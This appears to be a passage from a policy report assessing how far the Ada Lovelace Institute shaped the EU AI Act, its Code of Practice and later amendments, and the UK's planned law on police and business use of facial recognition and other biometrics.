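The difficulty with intended purpose also remains. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reports that some providers of general-purpose systems were trying to limit their regulatory exposure by prohibiting high-risk uses in their acceptable use policies. These providers must still meet the duties in Article 53, but the heavier duties for recruitment or credit scoring may pass to a customer who ignores the policy. This resembles the disclaimer the institute had warned about.

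Complainants do not have to show that they have suffered harm. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, authorities must take complaints "into account" in their surveillance of the market, but do not have to rule on each one. The legislators' reason, given in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, is that European and national law already provide effective remedies. Someone rejected by a recruitment tool, for example, could sue for discrimination, but would first have to find out how the tool worked. Article 86 helps with that, but only by entitling people to an explanation.

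### Who can claim the credit

The European Parliament had already proposed much of what the institute's 2023 briefing recommended, so the briefing was not the source of those ideas. All five of its recommendations on the AI Office begin by supporting something in Parliament's text. The briefing may still have helped MEPs defend these provisions against governments that wanted less.

The 2022 proposals came early enough to have shaped the European Parliament's version. The closest match is "deployer", which the Act defines in almost the same words as the institute did. But the institute had taken the Commission's definition of "user" and changed little except the name, and Edwards wrote that others were suggesting the same change. The institute was also not the first to call for redress. Computer Weekly's *EU Act 'must empower those affected by AI systems to take action'* notes that 114 organisations,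 including AlgorithmWatch and Access Now, had criticised its absence in November 2021. The institute drew openly on this coalition, and thanked reviewers from Access Now, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and the Future of Life Institute.

Even more groups and researchers made arguments similar to the institute's on general-purpose models. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* criticised the first draft of the Act for leaving them out. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, compared covering them in the Act to fitting "a square peg into a round hole". The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued against leaving foundation models to codes of conduct, and cited a small-business alliance that represented 45,000 enterprises. Stanford researchers argued that outsiders should be able to examine models, and the institute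 quoted this argument in its own briefing.

*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, is a likelier source of the two-level structure than the institute. It proposed reserving full regulation for "systemic foundation models", by analogy with EU rules for very large online platforms. The institute had been calling for attention to "systemic risk" since 2022, but it meant broad social harms that many kinds of AI might cause, such as the combined effect of misinformation on democracy. The Act uses the term only for risks specific to the most capable models.

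The institute's strongest claim to influence is perhaps the rule on giving notice of large training runs, because its request was more specific than anything in the European Parliament's text. However, the institute credited the idea to two other researchers, and MEPs had already wanted the AI Office to keep a record of such runs. In October 2023, during the negotiations, a US executive order also required companies to report their largest training runs.

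Companies such as Google argued against strict tiers, so the Act's inclusion of them was a partial win for the institute's side. The popularity of ChatGPT probably had more influence than any of the campaigners. Gstrein and colleagues describe legislators as surprised by it, and a law on AI that ignored such systems would then have been hard to defend. The institute generally lost where it asked for much more than MEPs did, as with independent assessment, staged release and a levy.

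Credit from decision-makers would strengthen the case that the institute influenced the Act. Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022) shows that other campaigners noticed Edwards's criticism, but no legislator, official or academic study appears to have credited the institute with a change to the Act. Such a credit would be easy to miss among thousands of amendments. On present evidence, the institute was an early and competent member of a large coalition and deserves a small share of the credit for what it won.

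### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail on model evaluation to a Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. Soon after the December 2023 deal on the Act, the institute's Brussels lead, Connor Dunlop, feared that the code would be voluntary and run by industry. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*, he called for all relevant groups to take part and for further legislation to make the results binding.

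When the third draft appeared in March 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute said the draft's safeguards had become "considerably diluted" since the first. The draft covered fewer risks and seemed to protect whistleblowers less. Gaia Marcus, the Institute's director, nevertheless welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from independent external assessment. She expected the draft to help companies comply but not to raise safety standards much, because it was based largely on their existing practices.

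Marcus also compared general-purpose models to car engines. She said regulators hold engines to safety standards instead of certifying each vehicle built with them. The comparison is weak because EU authorities approve whole types of vehicle as well as their parts. It also fits poorly with the institute's sociotechnical approach, since a car with a safe engine can still be unsafe.

The final Code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, and when the company has searched properly but failed to find a qualified evaluator.

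This partly meets the institute's main demand of 2023, and is the closest the EU has come to doing so. The company still chooses the evaluator, and an unfavourable report does not automatically stop a release. Companies can also decline to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, and show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

### Liability, enforcement and the Omnibus

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Dunlop, of the institute, called it essential to restart work on the directive in 2024. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A revised directive on defective products covers software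 sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help someone unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm.

Enforcement of the rules for models has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use its full powers through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But unlike the institute's proposal, the system relies mostly on officials finding problems after release.

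The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026. Technology companies had hoped it would relax the rules for models. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that the trade group CCIA, whose members include Google and Amazon, wanted a higher compute threshold. The consolidated text leaves Articles 51 and 53 unchanged, but the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says the threshold is under review.

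The Omnibus did more to delay the protections that the institute had prioritised in 2022. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties include fundamental rights assessments. The right to an explanation also depends on which systems count as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect until the duties apply.

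EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) calls the package "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The institute does not appear to have published a view, and it is not among the groups that Amnesty International's *EU* lists as having urged legislators to reject the package. The list does include Access Now, EDRi and the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, and people from all three had reviewed the institute's proposals in 2022.

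## Biometrics and facial recognition law in the UK

The UK has no law specific to facial recognition. Police forces rely on general policing powers, data protection and human rights law, and their own policies. The institute has worked on this gap since 2019, and in November 2026 the government promised to fill part of it.

Biometrics are data about the body or behaviour, such as faces, fingerprints or gait, that can be used to identify people, categorise them or draw conclusions about them. In live facial recognition, a camera picks out the faces of passers-by, and software turns each face into a set of measurements and compares it with a watchlist. If a face is similar enough to one on the watchlist, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

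### The evidence the institute built

The Ada Lovelace Institute began its work on biometrics with *Beyond face value* (2019), which it describes on its *Biometrics* page as the first national survey of opinion on facial recognition in the UK. The polling company YouGov questioned 4,109 adults online. About seven in ten accepted police use of the technology against crime, but 55% wanted the government to restrict police use. People were much warier of commercial use, with 77% uncomfortable with shops using it to track customers and 76% uncomfortable with employers using it in recruitment. These figures support regulation but give little support to a ban on police use.

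The institute then recruited 50 people from varied backgrounds for a Citizens' Biometrics Council, which met between February and October 2020, first in person and then online. Communities particularly affected by biometrics gave their views in separate workshops. One Council member said, "It all feels a bit secret." The Council wanted stronger law, an independent body to oversee the technology, and minimum standards for its design and use.

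The institute commissioned a legal review from the barrister Matthew Ryder QC in 2020. A Commons committee had asked for an independent review of biometric data, and the institute in effect supplied one. Ryder's review, published in June 2022, found the law in England and Wales fragmented and unclear. Data protection law gives biometric data its strongest protection only when somebody uses the data to identify a particular person. Weaker safeguards therefore apply when an employer uses software to score applicants' facial expressions, because the employer already knows who they are. Human rights law does not adequately cover private companies, and neither human rights law nor equality law is designed to prevent harm.

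Ryder made ten recommendations. He called for a statute that would apply to public and private bodies and cover the use of biometrics to classify people as well as identify them. Binding codes would set detailed rules for particular uses, and a national Biometrics Ethics Board would advise public bodies and publish its advice. He also recommended that everyone stop using live facial recognition in public until the statute and a binding code were in place.

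The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures* (2022), published alongside the review, proposed a regulator with more power than Ryder's advisory board. The regulator would check whether every biometric technology met scientific standards of accuracy, reliability and validity. Before a technology was used in public services, in publicly accessible places or in significant decisions about people, it would also decide whether that use was proportionate. The institute wanted a moratorium on using biometrics to identify people in public places, or to categorise them there or in public services, until Parliament passed a comprehensive law.

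The two checks follow from the sociotechnical approach. Software meant to judge a job applicant's honesty from their face might fail the scientific check. A facial recognition system could pass that check but fail the proportionality check, for example if police used it mainly to watch one minority neighbourhood.

### What the courts have required

The Court of Appeal had set the legal test in August 2020, in a case that Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought against South Wales Police with the support of the human rights organisation Liberty. It ruled the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also done too little to check the software for racial and sex bias. But the court did not say that Parliament had to legislate. A force could try to fix the faults with a better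 policy, and the police chose to do that.

A House of Lords committee had proposed new legislation and a national body to oversee police technology, and its chair, Baroness Hamwee, spoke in support of the institute's report in June 2022. The government rejected the committee's proposals that July, as Biometric Update's *UK government rejects Lords police inquiry's biometrics tech recommendations* reported. Over the following years, ministers maintained that "a comprehensive network of checks and balances" already existed. Police forces in England and Wales used facial recognition to scan nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before.

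In May 2025 the institute published a legal analysis comparing police guidance and policies with the Bridges judgment. It found that the police documents met some of the court's requirements but left the criteria for watchlists and deployments unclear. According to Computer Weekly's *UK biometric surveillance exists in ‘legal grey area’*, the institute's Nuala Polo said it was "not credible" to call the legal framework sufficient. The institute argued that if the rules fell short for live facial recognition by police, the most heavily governed use, they were even less adequate for shops and emotion-reading software. It also warned that a law for the police alone might encourage them to outsource work to companies with fewer obligations.

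The High Court reached a different view of London's police in April 2026. Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, was walking near London Bridge when a facial recognition system misidentified him as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy, arguing that it left officers too much discretion.

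The High Court rejected a challenge to the police's policy on live facial recognition in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). According to the court's summary, the policy allows the technology only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in operations to protect events and important sites, or in places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each use. The judges held that the policy did not have the faults found in *Bridges*.

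This is a setback for the institute's legal argument, at least as it applies to the country's largest force. But the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty, so the court did not settle either point. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) says the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that an appeal was expected. The institute can still argue that the law should change because a lawful policy is a weak safeguard if the police can rewrite it themselves.

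### The promised law

By then the government had already changed its position. In December 2025 it opened a consultation on a law for police use of biometrics. In a statement to Parliament titled *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*, the policing minister called facial recognition "powerful and effective" and said that a clearer legal framework would support its adoption (Jones, 2025). In May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, included the framework in a Police Reform Bill.

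The Home Office announced its decisions on 4 November. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the new body could seek a court injunction in extreme cases to stop a force using facial recognition. The government would write a binding code for the police in consultation with this body, and a separate one for businesses that use facial recognition against crime.

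The government had not introduced the bill by mid-November, and there was still no sign of it at the start of December. No promise in the table has a grade higher than "partly taken up", because a promised bill may not appear, as happened with the AI bill that Labour promised in 2024.

| What the institute wanted | Position in December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A law on identification by police | Promised in the Police Reform Bill | Partly taken up |
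| A law on identification by businesses | A binding code promised, for uses against crime | Partly taken up |
| A law on emotion inference by police | A promise to cover "similar technologies" | Partly taken up at most |
| A law on emotion inference by employers | Outside the promised business code | Not taken up |
| An independent regulator for police use | A new body promised, with power to seek injunctions | Partly taken up |
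| The same regulator for private use | No enforcement arrangements announced | Not taken up |
| Scientific standards | Independent tests for bias promised for police technology | Partly taken up |
| A regulator's approval before high-stakes uses | A duty of proportionality promised, but no approval stage announced | Partly taken up |
| Suspension of live facial recognition until a law passes | Police use expanded, although a Commons committee had sought a moratorium in 2019 | Endorsed in Parliament only |

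*Countermeasures* illustrated its argument with three cases: face scans in school lunch queues, surveillance of supermarket shoppers and emotion analysis in hiring. Only the supermarket case clearly falls within the government's planned framework. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the framework would cover public bodies engaged in law enforcement or certain safeguarding work, which is unlikely to include face scans in school lunch queues.

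Emotion inference is the hardest to assess. The consultation asked whether the law should cover technologies that infer behaviour or emotions, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* (2025). The November announcement does not mention these technologies. A law focused on facial recognition could regulate a camera that recognises a known thief but not one that flags a stranger as looking nervous, even though the science behind the second is much weaker.

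Several outside experts asked for the wider scope that the institute had proposed. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the framework to cover tools that classify people or infer information about them, and to bind tax and benefits officials as well as the police. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's consultation on new legal framework*, wanted primary legislation for general rules and safeguards, with detailed rules for specific uses in secondary law. This resembles Ryder's statute and codes. Page's commentary on the High Court case, *Two cameras, two rules*, argued for consistent standards for police and private cameras in public places.

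William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, also agrees with much of the institute's case. He had asked for a body with powers of audit and inspection. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether each technology was acceptable, how businesses would be made to comply and whether the new body would have enough money. On the first question, the institute had proposed in 2022 that the regulator decide before anyone used the technology in a high-stakes setting.

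### How the EU limits police use

Article 5 of the EU AI Act shows how much stricter a law could be. It bans police from using biometrics to identify people in public in real time, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours, a rule Liberty wants the UK to copy.

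The British plan would limit live facial recognition to places where officers believe wanted people "could be present". That is nearly always true in a busy town centre, so the limit's effect will depend largely on the code. The High Court accepted a senior officer's authorisation as a safeguard, whereas the EU requires approval from outside the police.

Article 5 also bans emotion inference in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The institute's hiring example would therefore be illegal in the EU, while the UK has announced no comparable ban. The EU and UK differ less on facial recognition in shops, because the EU's ban on real-time identification applies only to law enforcement.

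### Would a suspension have cost public safety?

The Home Office says fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. If police had stopped using them, some of those suspects would probably have stayed free for longer.

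The arrests are better evidence than the fall in crime, because nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras. But the arrests do not show how many suspects the police would have found anyway. In November 2026, the Home Affairs Committee began to examine whether police technologies deliver their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

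At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching their conditions. The other 79 may all have been correctly identified, so a more accurate algorithm might not have prevented those stops. Some people will consider the stops proportionate because police caught the seven, while others will object to stopping people who have committed no new offence. The institute argues that the police should not be left to decide alone how many such stops are acceptable.

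That is a good argument for a law, but a weaker one for suspending police use until a law exists. A suspension that began in June 2022 would have lasted more than four years by now, with no certain end. It might have pushed ministers to legislate sooner, but they could also have left it in place, depriving the police of a useful tool. A temporary rule restricting live facial recognition to suspects in serious crimes would have kept most of the benefit with less harm to everyone else. The case for suspending emotion inference is much stronger, because the public would lose little if police waited for proof that it works.

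### Why ministers changed course

The institute's 2025 analysis came too late to have started the change. When Computer Weekly asked about it that May, the Home Office already intended to publish plans for facial recognition within months. Jones said in December that the government had spent the past year listening to all sides, which puts the start of that work at around the end of 2024. The Ryder review and *Countermeasures* were early enough to have contributed, but so were many other calls for a law, from a Commons committee, the Lords committee, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and two former biometrics commissioners. Big Brother Watch considers the law its own achievement, calling it "our longstanding demand" in *Civil Liberties Risks to Watch For in the King’s Speech* (2026).

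Legal challenges explain part of the change. Bridges showed that a police force could lose in court, and the London case was still pending when the consultation opened. But the police won that case in April 2026, and the government still put the law in the King's Speech a few weeks later, so fear of losing cannot be the whole explanation.

The government's wish to use facial recognition more widely, on a secure legal footing, explains more about the law. Ministers presented it from the start as a way to support adoption, and the Home Office statement referred to use at "significantly greater scale". In January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the government announced a large expansion, which Liberty (2026) said undermined the consultation. The government has since put £11 million into tripling the number of vans with live facial recognition. The measures also fit this motive.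 Clearer powers and a national code make expansion easier. Ministers have not promised a suspension or a requirement for a regulator's prior approval, either of which would slow expansion.

The institute had made a similar argument. Polo said in 2025 that legal uncertainty was holding back careful organisations that wanted to know how to use biometrics safely. This gave ministers who liked the technology a reason to regulate it, though the police already knew that legal uncertainty was a problem.

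The institute's best claim to influence is probably the binding code for businesses that the government added in its response to the consultation. Most earlier calls for a law concerned only the police, while Ryder and the institute had included private companies since 2022. Page described the consultation as narrowly focused on law enforcement, but Page and others pressed for wider rules while it was under way, so the credit is shared. The ICO's *What we have achieved so far on AI and biometrics* cites joint work with the institute on public expectations, but the Home Office's announcement does not mention the institute.
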